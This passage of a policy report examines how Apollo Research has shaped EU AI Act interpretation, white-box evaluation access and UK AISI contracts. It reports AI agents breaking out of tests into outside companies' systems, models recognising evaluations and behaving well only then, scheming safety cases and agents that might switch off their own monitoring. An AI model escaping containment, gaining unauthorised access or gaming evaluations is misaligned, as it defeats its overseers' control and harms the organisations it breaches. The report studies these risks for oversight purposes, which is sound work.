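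The last route covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that someone uses in the EU. Output includes content, predictions, recommendations and decisions. A company could run an agent only in America and still come under the Act if it sends the agent's research results to European staff who use them. Under a literal reading, a single summary emailed to a colleague in Madrid would be enough. Recital 22 narrows this to output that the company intends for use in the EU, which excludes a stray email but still covers regular collaboration between offices.

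A company that falls under the Act by one of these routes doesn't automatically take on the duties that interest Apollo. The Act's rules for deployers mostly concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Only the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has to test it for dangers like loss of control, so Pistillo still needs to show that the Act's rules for models apply as well as its rules for systems.

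### From the system to the model inside it

The wording of Article 2(1)(a) is a serious obstacle. It covers companies that put systems into service or place models on the market, but does not mention putting a model into service. If legislators left this out on purpose, a company can use a model in-house for years without having any duties under Article 55.

Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97 and has five steps:

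1. The models that companies use in-house are often their most capable general-purpose ones.
2. To be useful, such a model needs tools and permissions, so the company builds it into a system.
3. The company puts that system into service when it makes it available to its staff in the EU.
4. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
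5. The duties for models therefore apply, including those in Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk.

Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve is a good example of the first two steps. It runs on Google's Gemini models, and Google used it to make its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of those same models. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would perversely apply the Act to in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models while exempting those built on the most powerful ones.

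The argument is fairly persuasive up to this point. But in the recital's next sentence, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, legislators wrote that the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not answer it there. It is the most obvious objection to the five steps, because "in any case" suggests that legislators meant it to override the sentence on which step 4 depends.

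The recital's next sentence favours Apollo again, saying that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do. Apollo is worried only about these models, so this sentence is arguably a better basis for its case than the argument from system integration. But the recital then repeats an exclusion from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A model outside the definition can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so the sentence about systemic risk does not cover it.

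Each side can cite two sentences of the recital, but the recital has limited legal weight. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them. Pistillo relies on that rule to dismiss an inconvenient phrase in Recital 109. An AI company could use the same rule against step 4 by arguing that a recital can't add "putting a model into service" to an article that omits it.

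### The research exceptions

A system or model that falls within Article 2(1) may still be exempt under two later paragraphs. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has "specifically developed" and deployed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

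Pistillo reads the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, emphasising the words "specifically" and "sole". On this reading, the exemption covers a system only if the company built it for science and uses it for nothing else. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify, even if its developer described nearly all its in-house work as research. Under Recital 25, other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when researchers use them, which supports this reading. The recital also treats "product-oriented" research separately, so Pistillo concludes that only purely scientific research is exempt.

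The Act defines neither kind, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which defines both. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product- and process-oriented research means scientific work related to developing a product or developing a substance further, for instance in a pilot plant. Pistillo derives two criteria from this, scale and purpose, and applies them to AI:

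| Kind of research | In chemicals | In AI, on Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific (exempt) | Laboratory tests on small quantities, with measures to limit exposure | Training a deliberately flawed model to study how it fails; working out what happens inside a small model |
| Product-oriented (covered once in service) | Scaling up or improving a production process | Training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems; getting more work out of the chips |

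The analogy is useful because it ties the exemption to how many people an accident could hurt. Chemists working with small quantities behind a fume hood can hurt few people if something goes wrong, so the law can impose fewer requirements on them. The same reasoning applies to a small, isolated model that researchers have broken on purpose, but not to an agent that can modify a company's whole code base.

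But the analogy has weak points, several of which Pistillo acknowledges. Scientific research can be large in scale. The Large Hadron Collider is purely scientific, and about 3,000 people signed one of the papers announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson. Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also suggests a different answer. Its recitals interpret scientific research broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. An AI company would prefer that comparison, which is at least as close to AI as the one with chemicals. If a court dropped scale and relied on purpose alone, the boundary would become unclear. For example, an in-house model might discover a new way for networks to learn, which would be a scientific result until the company used it to train its next product.

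REACH can also count against Pistillo's argument. It already had a definition with a limit on quantity, but legislators didn't use it in the AI Act. They may have wanted a looser definition, or they may not have considered using REACH's.

Article 2(8) is easier to reconcile with Apollo's position. Pistillo argues that it concerns the period before any deployment, whether internal or external. A company can plan, train and test a model under the exemption, which ends when the company starts using the system, even if only its own staff use it. It remains unclear whether all of these activities are exempt or only some. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions."

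### The Commission and the product-law objection

The European Commission accepts part of Apollo's conclusion. Its guidelines on general-purpose models, as reproduced by Freshfields, count use for internal processes as a way of placing a model on the market, alongside routes such as cloud services, downloads and chatbots. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts only if the processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or affect the rights of people in the EU.

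These guidelines came out several months before Apollo's memorandum, so the memorandum can't have influenced them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* could have, since it appeared six days before the Commission opened its consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025. But the Commission's conditions are the reverse of those in Recital 97, which legislators had adopted in 2024, so officials could have derived them without Apollo's work.

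The guidelines leave out the case that matters most to Apollo, a model that a company uses to build better models and never offers to anyone. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission had also promised to clarify which duties apply during development, but the guidelines contain no significant explanation. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

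In September 2026 the Commission took a broader position, telling Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act provides some support for this. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen well before release. Apollo's reading is narrower in this respect, because Pistillo accepts that duties begin only when a company puts a system into service, so the Commission probably didn't get its position from the memorandum.

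Other lawyers object to the whole approach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. Product law generally regulates what a manufacturer supplies and leaves its internal work to other rules. On this view, once a model becomes a product, the lifecycle duties cover its whole history, but they don't apply to a model that never becomes one. But Gori also said there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. Eliška Andrš comes closer to Apollo's position in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), arguing that companies can't assume the Act excludes models they keep in-house.

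Apollo's case seems good for in-house models that help run a commercial service and doubtful for models that only do research. The second group includes the models that *AI Behind Closed Doors* presents as most worrying.

### A coding agent with users in Dublin

Suppose a company in California trains a model using more computing power than the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The company doesn't release the model, but builds a coding agent around it and gives the agent to its 3,000 employees, 200 of whom work in Dublin. The model, the coding tools and the permission to edit files together form an AI system.

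The Dublin staff use the agent to maintain the company's public chatbot. The company has therefore put the system into service for its own use in the EU, and its Irish subsidiary is a deployer. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market. Article 2(6) doesn't exempt the company, because maintaining a chatbot isn't scientific research. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply either if the chatbot could not run without this work. The company would have all the duties in Article 55, even though no customer has ever used the model.

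Small changes to the facts make the case much weaker:

| Use of the agent | Argument for applying Article 55 | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Both offices maintain the public chatbot | Own use in the EU, essential to a service | The company has supplied the model to nobody |
| Both offices use it only to develop the next model | Own use in the EU; product-oriented research | Purely internal process; model used only for research and development |
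| Only California uses it, and Dublin receives the finished code | Output used in the EU | System never in service in the EU, so the step from system to model fails |
| A test team runs it in a closed environment | The Commission's view that duties start with training | Article 2(8), even on Apollo's reading |

A company's lawyers would find the third row the most tempting. By switching the agent off for 200 people in Dublin, the company could escape most of Apollo's argument while the other 2,800 kept using the agent. The danger of losing control of it would be the same. A law that depends on access to the EU market is poorly suited to a risk that can arise entirely in California, and no reading of Article 2 can fully fix this.

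The company would regain its duties if it later released the model in the EU. If it had signed the Code, it would then have to describe how it had used the model in-house, including to develop and oversee other models. That description would give the AI Office a record of internal deployment, but only after the period in which the in-house model was ahead of anything on the market. The Code also names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

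### When agents left the laboratory

This was mostly a dispute for specialists until 2026, when several companies' agents broke out of tests and into other people's computers. In May, OpenAI's models reached RubyGems, a library of code for the programming language Ruby. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 18 September, Google admitted that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, Gemini had guessed credentials that it believed the test allowed it to use.

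The Hugging Face break-in is closely relevant to Apollo's arguments about internal models. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the AI Act's scientific panel that the Commission had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models can't escape.

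Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, writes that the decision to open formal proceedings could slip from December to January.

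Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents at all, because they happened during tests and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. The Commission could reply that an agent that has reached the internet is no longer in a test environment, and that the exemption does not cover real-world testing. This argument is weakened by the Act's definition of such testing as something a company does to gather data, since neither company meant to test its agents on outside parties. A better argument is that some of the models may already have been on the market, in which case their providers had duties under Article 55 anyway. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

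Apollo's reading would help the Commission only if OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using the research model for their daily work. In that case, the company had put the model into service, and the exemption for testing had ended. If the model existed only in tests, Apollo's reading of Article 2(8) leaves it outside the Act, and the Commission would have to rely on its broader claim that duties begin with training.

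It is also unclear which incidents the Act requires companies to report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and Soares writes that EU officials have admitted the Act required it to. Officials therefore seem to believe that the Act covers at least some accidents during testing. A formal case could establish whether they are right.

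The break-ins alone explain these inquiries. Apollo contributed by publishing a detailed analysis of the legal problem nine months before the Commission's lawyers seriously needed one. In May 2026 Pistillo submitted an expanded version as a chapter of legal commentary, which lawyers and judges are more likely to consult than a memorandum from an AI safety group.

### Does rigorous testing require white-box access?

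On 20 May 2026, Apollo Research argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* that the "state of the art" in safety testing must advance along with the models. Black-box tests, in which evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, had been valuable for a preliminary assessment. But Apollo argued that evaluators need to see more when looking for deception and other hidden behaviour that could lead to loss of control.

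The legal argument also draws on two existing duties, the Act's duty on state-of-the-art evaluations and the Code's duty on models that deceive their testers. Apollo's own experiments showed that models can recognise tests, so a model may behave well in a black-box test only because it has detected the test. If examining the model's internals could reveal whether this had happened, an evaluation that omits this step is no longer state of the art.

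Pistillo cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to recognise evaluations and used it to check how that recognition was affected by activation steering, which changes the signals inside a network while it runs. The experiment provides some evidence that a tester could, in principle, suppress a model's sense of being in a test and see whether it still behaved well. This is more direct than trying to make the scenario too realistic for the model to recognise as a test.

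But a duty to use white-box methods doesn't require a company to let outsiders use them. OpenAI or Google could meet the most demanding reading of "state of the art" by having its own staff inspect the activations, while an outside evaluator saw only the outputs. Apollo therefore needs a further premise, that a company can't be trusted to judge its own model. That is a good reason for outside testing, and the Code partly accepts it by requiring external evaluators in many cases. How much those evaluators must be able to see is a separate question, and the Code promises them "adequate" access, including to internals "as appropriate".

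The drafting history also counts against Apollo. The second draft committed providers to moving gradually towards white-box access, and the chairs replaced this with the softer wording. A company could reasonably object to an interpretation that restores what the drafters removed. Apollo's best answer is that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Access that was excessive in July 2025 may be necessary once models routinely recognise black-box tests, and the AI Office could decide this without changing the text.

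Another objection, a scientific one, is that a technique that works on a model built for an experiment may fail on a commercial one. Steering might also change the model's behaviour in unintended ways, so that a tester would be measuring those side effects. "State of the art" ought to mean the best method that works reliably, and nobody has yet shown that activation-based tests work reliably on the largest models.

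White-box access covers several things, and it would be easier to agree on them separately:

| What the evaluator can see | What it adds | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model's full reasoning | Shows whether the model wrote that it was in a test | Rivals could use leaked reasoning to train their own models |
| Activations, with the ability to alter them | May reveal or suppress recognition the model doesn't write down | Needs the company's engineers and may expose trade secrets |
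| The weights themselves | Lets the evaluator retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | A thief would have the whole model |

The case for the first row, access to hidden reasoning, is already strong. Apollo read o3's hidden reasoning to count how often the model suspected a test and to see what happened when researchers removed such thoughts, and neither required the weights. AISI has found that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, and the second row will matter more if this continues. The third row, giving evaluators the weights, is rarely necessary because a company can retrain the model on its own machines to an evaluator's instructions.

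Security is the most justifiable objection companies can make to giving evaluators deep access. The Code requires them to protect their models from theft, and every outsider with deep access adds an account that could be stolen and a laptop that could be lost. An evaluator that works for several competing laboratories is an especially attractive target. Microsoft's complaint about "non-restrictive" access was partly about security. Confidentiality is a separate problem, because even an honest evaluator learns how a model works and may test a rival's model the following month.

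Secure access is now studied in its own right. In May 2026, the month of Apollo's argument, the British defence think tank RUSI published a taskforce report on the subject, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). One basic precaution is for the evaluator to write the test and the company to run it on its own computers, releasing only the results. This largely deals with the risk of model theft, but it requires some trust in the company, which could in theory run the test on a different version of the model.

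Embedded evaluators would go further. These outside experts would work inside the company for months, on its machines and under its security rules, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants. For Apollo's purposes, the large advantage over testing before release is that they could watch how the company uses its models in-house. They would notice if a coding agent had gained permission to edit its own monitoring software, which an evaluator given a finished model for 20 days would have no reason to ask about.

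Nuclear inspectors, however, work for a regulator, and a plant's owner can't remove them. An evaluator whose access depends on a contract with the company can lose it for asking awkward questions, and people who share an office with a team for months tend to adopt its assumptions. The Code protects evaluators against retaliation, but those rules were written for testers of released models, and it is doubtful that they cover an evaluator embedded in a company to test an unreleased one. An evaluator appointed by the AI Office would be in a stronger position. The Act already allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, but to do so for an unreleased model, the Commission would first have to win the argument about Article 2.

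## Contracts, joint work and appointments

The AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts, and officials in both Brussels and London already buy expertise of this kind. A contract or an appointment is better evidence of influence than a published argument, because somebody in government had to choose the adviser and usually had to pay. But it doesn't prove that the advice changed a decision. Officials may listen to an adviser without using the work. They may also use it, for instance by commissioning a test, but then never run the test or decide anything differently because of it.

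### Partners within five months

On 30 October 2023, two days before the demonstration at Bletchley, Ian Hogarth announced a partnership with Apollo in *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He wrote that his team had been working with Apollo to understand the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. The taskforce was preparing ten-minute demonstrations for delegates on four subjects, including loss of control.

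The work had begun before the announcement, so Apollo may already have been a partner when it published its recommendations that month. If so, the recommendations were closer to a contractor's suggestions to a client than to outside lobbying.

Hogarth described recruiting leading researchers as his hardest problem, since the government could not match what AI companies paid. Partners supplied skills he could not hire, and he singled out biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour. Apollo and one other newcomer brought the number of partners to 11. Soon after the summit there were 22, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, when the institute had two dozen researchers. A partnership was therefore a sign of trust, but many organisations had one.

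### The deception contract

By May 2024 AISI had contracted Apollo to build evaluations of deceptive abilities jointly with the institute's staff. Apollo disclosed this in its first annual review but gave no price, dates or description of what it delivered. No published procurement notice appears to name Apollo. One likely reason is that Apollo was then a project of Rethink Priorities, a US charity. Apollo told donors to give through Rethink, and such a sponsor normally signs a project's contracts too.

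One plausible match is the £155,011.76 that the department awarded Rethink on 15 February 2024 for work described only by its title, DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation of AI* (2024). The subject fits, and so does the date, which falls between the partnership and Apollo's review. Officials skipped a competition on the ground that only Rethink could supply the service, which makes more sense if they wanted a particular specialist team hosted by Rethink.

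But the notice mentions neither Apollo nor deception. *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* says that Rethink Priorities sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024, including the AI research group Epoch. The notice's reason for skipping a competition isn't distinctive either. Three weeks earlier, officials had used almost the same words in DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024), an award to another taskforce partner, Gryphon Scientific. The department's payment records might settle the question.

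Nothing connects Rethink's later contracts to Apollo. An order form from DSIT (2024) covers private "capture the flag" tests, which are hacking puzzles, and lists Crystal Peak as the key subcontractor. In July 2025 Rethink's British arm won a much larger contract, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), against 17 other bids. Mistakenly counting this second contract as Apollo's would multiply its apparent earnings from AISI by about 30.

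| Date | Supplier | Work for the British government | Value | Connection to Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Gryphon Scientific | Research for AISI's safety programmes | £267,618 | None |
| February 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Sets of tasks for evaluating AI systems | £155,012 | Possible |
| December 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Private hacking tests | £817,500 (estimated first-year charges) | None known |
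| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | £5 million | None known |

Even if the February 2024 award was Apollo's, the sum would have paid only a few specialists for some months. How AISI used the tests matters more. Apollo has shaped how a government looks for deception if AISI staff still run later versions of the tests on each new model, but the contract bought little if the tests went out of date within a year. There is a good reason to keep this private, since developers could train on published tests and models could learn to recognise them. But the secrecy also means that the best British evidence that officials used Apollo's expertise doesn't show whether it had any effect.

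In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that it had expanded its partnership with AISI over the previous six months.

Apollo has also received a British grant, this time under its own name. The UK Government's *AI Futures Grants Partners* page lists it among 16 organisations that received money for the costs of bringing AI researchers to the UK, such as visas, the health surcharge and moving belongings. The others include Oxford University and a company that plans charging points for electric cars. The grant shows that ministers wanted AI talent in Britain and has little to do with Apollo's advice.

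### Shared software and a shared argument

Apollo and AISI also use the same tools. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, Apollo replaced its in-house testing software with Inspect, AISI's free library. Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) describes the drawbacks. Moving the old tests would take weeks and introduce new bugs, and Apollo would lose control over design decisions, such as how strictly the software checks data types. In return, Apollo expected features that would have taken it months to build, including secure sandboxes for agents.

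In this case, most of the influence ran from the government to Apollo. AISI used the decision to advertise Inspect in June 2026, listing Apollo first among its users. But Apollo also had some influence on Inspect. It reported that Inspect's developers often added a feature the morning after it asked for one, and that they took its design objections seriously. These were small software changes, but they are among the few cases in which Apollo describes a request, a prompt response and a result. By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, so Apollo was one demanding user among many.

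Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests to its partners' software, but a test written in Inspect can go straight to AISI or any other government institute that has adopted the library.

Apollo's staff also wrote a 2024 paper with researchers from AISI and elsewhere on safety cases for scheming. It sets out three arguments a developer could make for releasing a model:

- The model can't reason its way to scheming.
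- It might scheme, but it isn't able to do serious harm that way.
- Even if it schemes competently, the developer's controls will stop it.

A month later, Apollo's own experiments had undermined the first argument, and Apollo no longer thought developers could rely on it. It planned to test for harm next, for example by checking whether a model could plant a hidden flaw in another AI system, and then to test controls. AISI's sandbox experiment of December 2026, in which a monitor tried to catch models escaping, tested the third argument. AISI may have had the idea independently, but people at the two organisations had worked on the problem together as co-authors, so it is hard to say whose idea it was.

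### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments agreed to commission an international review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Britain pays for much of the work. In May 2025 it awarded £720,000 to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio then directed, to deliver the 2025–26 edition, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). DSIT held no competition and justified the choice by citing Mila's concentration of deep-learning researchers and the way Bengio had organised the institute around his research. AISI, which is part of the department, acts as secretariat, and the Crown owns the text of the report's second interim update (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

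Charlotte Stix contributed to the chapter on loss of control in the 2026 edition. Her contribution brought Apollo's expertise into an official document, but it is limited evidence about the British government. Under the contract, Mila had to "identify, source and recruit" the experts, so ministers did not necessarily pick her. Another writer would probably also have cited Apollo's scheming tests, because a review of existing research must cover the main experiments on its subject and these were among the best known by 2025.

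The EU Code's drafters drew on the report's interim version, so a chapter in the 2026 edition could shape a later revision of the Code.

According to Apollo Research, Bengio cited its trading-agent experiment in a statement for a US Senate forum on AI before he began work as one of the Code's chairs. He has also written an article in TIME with Apollo about AI models that companies keep in-house. This strengthens the case that the Code's drafters knew Apollo's evidence on deception at first hand. Bengio may have cited the experiment because he was already worried, so the citation does not show that the evidence changed his mind.

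### The Loss of Control Playbook

Apollo published its own account of loss of control, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, on 24 November 2025, while work on the 2026 edition was under way. The paper opens by objecting that laws and company policies now refer to loss of control without agreeing on what it is. Some definitions include faults that already occur, while others cover only a superintelligent system that nobody can stop.

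Apollo's researchers reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They compared these by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to halt the harm once it starts. The scenarios fell into three groups:

| Degree | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold at which US agencies treat an event as national in scale |
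| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible: human extinction |

The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 would probably count as deviations. This category is useful to officials because it lets them acknowledge the incident without treating it as the start of a catastrophe. But the scale measures damage more than control, so an agent that escapes completely but does little harm ranks at the bottom. The scale also has no clear place for a future in which humanity survives but never regains control, because the top category requires extinction and the middle one assumes that people can contain the damage. A European regulator would also need to replace the American threshold with its own.

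In the second half of the *Playbook*, Apollo argues that the science of measuring what models can do, and tend to do, is not yet mature enough to support regulation by itself, even though Apollo measures both. It therefore recommends controlling the context in which people deploy a model, the model's affordances and its permissions, none of which requires knowing whether the model is scheming. For example, a coding agent in a laboratory that develops AI works in a high-stakes context. The ability to edit the training software is an affordance, which the laboratory should withhold unless the task needs it. If the task does need it, the laboratory can still deny the agent permission to make changes without a person's approval.

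Apollo expects such limits to erode as competition pushes companies to give agents more freedom. It argues that at some point an AI system would have enough ability, resources and permission for a single malfunction to set off one of the two graver outcomes. Apollo says governments should try to delay that point and have emergency plans ready.

The three degrees can't have shaped the EU Code, which came out four months earlier and which the *Playbook* cites. They came late for the 2026 safety report, but its writers still had time to borrow them. Stix could have brought the scheme to the writers, but neither possibility is evidence that they used it.

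### Who tests for the AI Office

In spring 2025 the AI Office announced a tender for outside help with enforcing the Act, worth €9,080,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six lots each cover one kind of systemic risk, and the sixth is for software and infrastructure to test AI agents.

The tender notice for the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* contract sets out broadly the same tasks for each risk. A contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to agree on how harm could occur and at what point a model becomes too risky. It then builds new tests that stay private to the Commission, adapts existing public ones, and writes a standard procedure for using them. It also briefs officials regularly and carries out complex evaluations on request.

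One loss-of-control scenario might be an agent that switches off its own monitoring. The contractor would help decide how often a model may do this in tests before the AI Office intervenes, which is much closer to making a regulatory decision than replying to a consultation is.

| Lot | Subject | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
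| 2 | Cyber offence | Not established |
| 3 | Loss of control | Not established |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; leader not established |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | Not established |

The first row comes from *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), in which the American nonprofit announced three years of work. Its consortium includes organisations of roughly Apollo's type, so being small or specialised did not rule an organisation out. Technopolis Group, a consultancy whose contract runs to the end of 2028, had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, so previous work for an official body does not seem to have been a disadvantage either.

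Apollo is not among the contractors named for these two lots. The third lot is the obvious fit for Apollo, but it could not be established who won it or whether Apollo bid or took part. Apollo's tests could be used even if it has no contract, because the winner must adapt existing public tests and Apollo has published some of the best-known ones on scheming. If Apollo did win a share of the lot, that would be its most important role in Europe so far.

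### Meetings and private demonstrations

Apollo Research lists meetings with the EU AI Office, AISI and its French, Korean and Singaporean counterparts, members of both Houses of Parliament, and many in the US government, including intelligence officers, congressional committees and the State Department. It also gives briefings on request and has developed several demonstrations that it shows only in private.

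A request from an official means more than a meeting Apollo sought, because it suggests the official thought Apollo had something to offer. Private demonstrations can also work, as the one at Bletchley suggests. But Apollo doesn't say which officials asked for which briefing, or what they did afterwards. Europe and Britain also make up only a small part of the list, so its length exaggerates Apollo's presence in either.

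Apollo presented its early-warning scheme, based on "precursory capabilities", at a conference on safety frameworks that AISI organised. AISI's staff were therefore shown the scheme, which makes it somewhat more likely that Apollo contributed to AISI's benchmark for early signs of self-replication. However, a testing institute could easily have thought of looking for component skills by itself.

Apollo's claim to have informed "legislative frameworks on both sides of the Atlantic" is much harder to support. "Informed" is a weak word, since it covers briefing an official who ignores the advice, but "legislative" is a strong one. The AI Act came too early for Apollo to have informed it, and Britain has no frontier-AI law. On the European side, the claim can refer at most to the Code, which is voluntary, to guidance, or to proposals that never became law. The papers Apollo lists beneath the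 claim are proposals for early-warning schemes and a system for reporting incidents.

### Does AISI still need outsiders?

AISI has far more researchers than the taskforce had when it sought Apollo's help, and it publishes its own experiments on escape and monitoring. It also freely shares much of the know-how that once distinguished specialist evaluators. In June 2026 it released an "Engineering Playbook" describing how to run untrusted code safely, control access to models and host large ones, so that new evaluators do not have to start from nothing.

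Yet AISI has bought more outside work as it has grown, most clearly through the £5 million contract of July 2025. In a notice about an earlier contract, which began in October 2024, DSIT (2025) explained that the institute needed external evaluations to "massively increase" the number in its collection. Models improve quickly and old tests become too easy, so even a large team can run short of new ones. AISI also pays for criticism of its own methods, which its staff can't supply independently. In October 2025 it commissioned the French nonprofit SaferAI to review how it assesses risk, for £63,542.92 (DSIT, *Justification*, 2025).

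AISI no longer needs to be told that models can deceive, but Apollo can still provide difficult specialist tests, second opinions and access that the institute lacks. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a four-month trial in which six evaluators worked with OpenAI across training, testing and internal deployment. AISI has no legal right to observe these stages, and Apollo can do so only with OpenAI's agreement. A government relying on Apollo's findings would have to take that into account.

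The AI Office has far fewer safety specialists than AISI, and it has to enforce a law as well as study models. It is paying contractors to help set its thresholds and build its tests, while AISI has a large team of its own for this work. An outside evaluator that wins the contract can therefore have more influence on decisions at the AI Office than at AISI.

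## What research on lobbying says about small organisations

Political scientists have studied for decades how outsiders shape EU and British decisions. They call all such efforts lobbying, whether by a chemicals company, a trade union or a charity, so the term covers Apollo's advice too. Apollo's own record is too short to show how often it should expect to succeed, but the largest studies compare thousands of attempts to influence policy and give some idea of the odds for an organisation like it.

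### How researchers measure influence

Researchers can trace a decision through drafts, letters and interviews, and look for the argument that changed it. Comparing the drafts of the Code of Practice with Apollo's positions is a simple version of this method. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, accepts that such case studies can be very reliable about the case itself, but points out that they don't support general claims about interest groups. They also favour advisers who leave documents behind. If a company's lobbyist settled a clause by phone, a researcher who reads the file may credit a charity whose letter asked for the same thing.

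Researchers can instead compare what each group wanted with what officials decided. This works for thousands of groups at once, but it measures success, and a successful group may only have been lucky. A charity that asks for what the Commission already intended to do gets a perfect score without changing anything. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, admit that they can't rule this out, but argue that luck alone would not make one type of group consistently more successful than another. Pure luck would not, but a type of group could also do well because it usually wants what the Commission wants.

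The simplest way to measure influence is to ask the participants which lobbyists had it. They know about conversations that were never recorded. But lobbyists have funders and members to impress, officials like to appear independent, and both forget things. Some earlier studies avoided these problems by measuring access to officials instead. Klüver objects that access doesn't show who succeeded, and Apollo's list of meetings has the same limitation.

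Britain has less research of this kind than the EU. *Who Gets What in British Politics -- and How?*, a study of lobbying around government policies from 2001 to 2007, attributes this to the difficulty of measuring influence and a shortage of data.

### Coalitions count for more than their members

Klüver collected the submissions of 2,696 interest groups to Commission consultations on 56 policy initiatives. She used a program called Wordfish to estimate each group's position from how often it used particular words, and did the same for the Commission's early draft, its formal proposal and the final law. She counted a group as successful if the policy moved towards its position.

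She treated all the groups on the same side of the Commission's early draft as a coalition, even if they had never spoken to each other. She measured how much information each coalition supplied by counting the words in its members' submissions, leaving out contact details and quotations from the draft. Each extra percentage point in a coalition's share of the words raised its members' odds of success by 2.2% while the Commission was drafting, and by 1.8% in the later negotiations. A coalition that supplied 60% of the words instead of 40% would therefore raise its members' odds at the drafting stage by about half. How much any single group wrote made no significant difference.

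This is discouraging for a small organisation that hopes to win an argument alone, but much less so for one with allies that write at length. Word count is also a crude measure of information. By that measure, fifty pages of general complaints from a trade association would outweigh a two-page account of an experiment that nobody else has run.

Voltolini (2013, *Book Review*), reviewing Klüver's later book, which also covers 56 issues, points out that the method misses groups that lobby without answering consultations. The method also can't show how information changed anybody's mind. Both problems are serious for a study of Apollo, which has described most of its policy work as private.

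### Why business often loses

Dür and colleagues interviewed Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. On each disputed issue, the officials placed the prominent companies, associations and campaigners on a scale from 0 to 100. They also placed the final outcome and the "reversion point", which is what would have happened if no new law had passed. This gave the researchers 1,043 positions on 112 issues. For each one they calculated:

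success = |position − reversion point| − |position − outcome|

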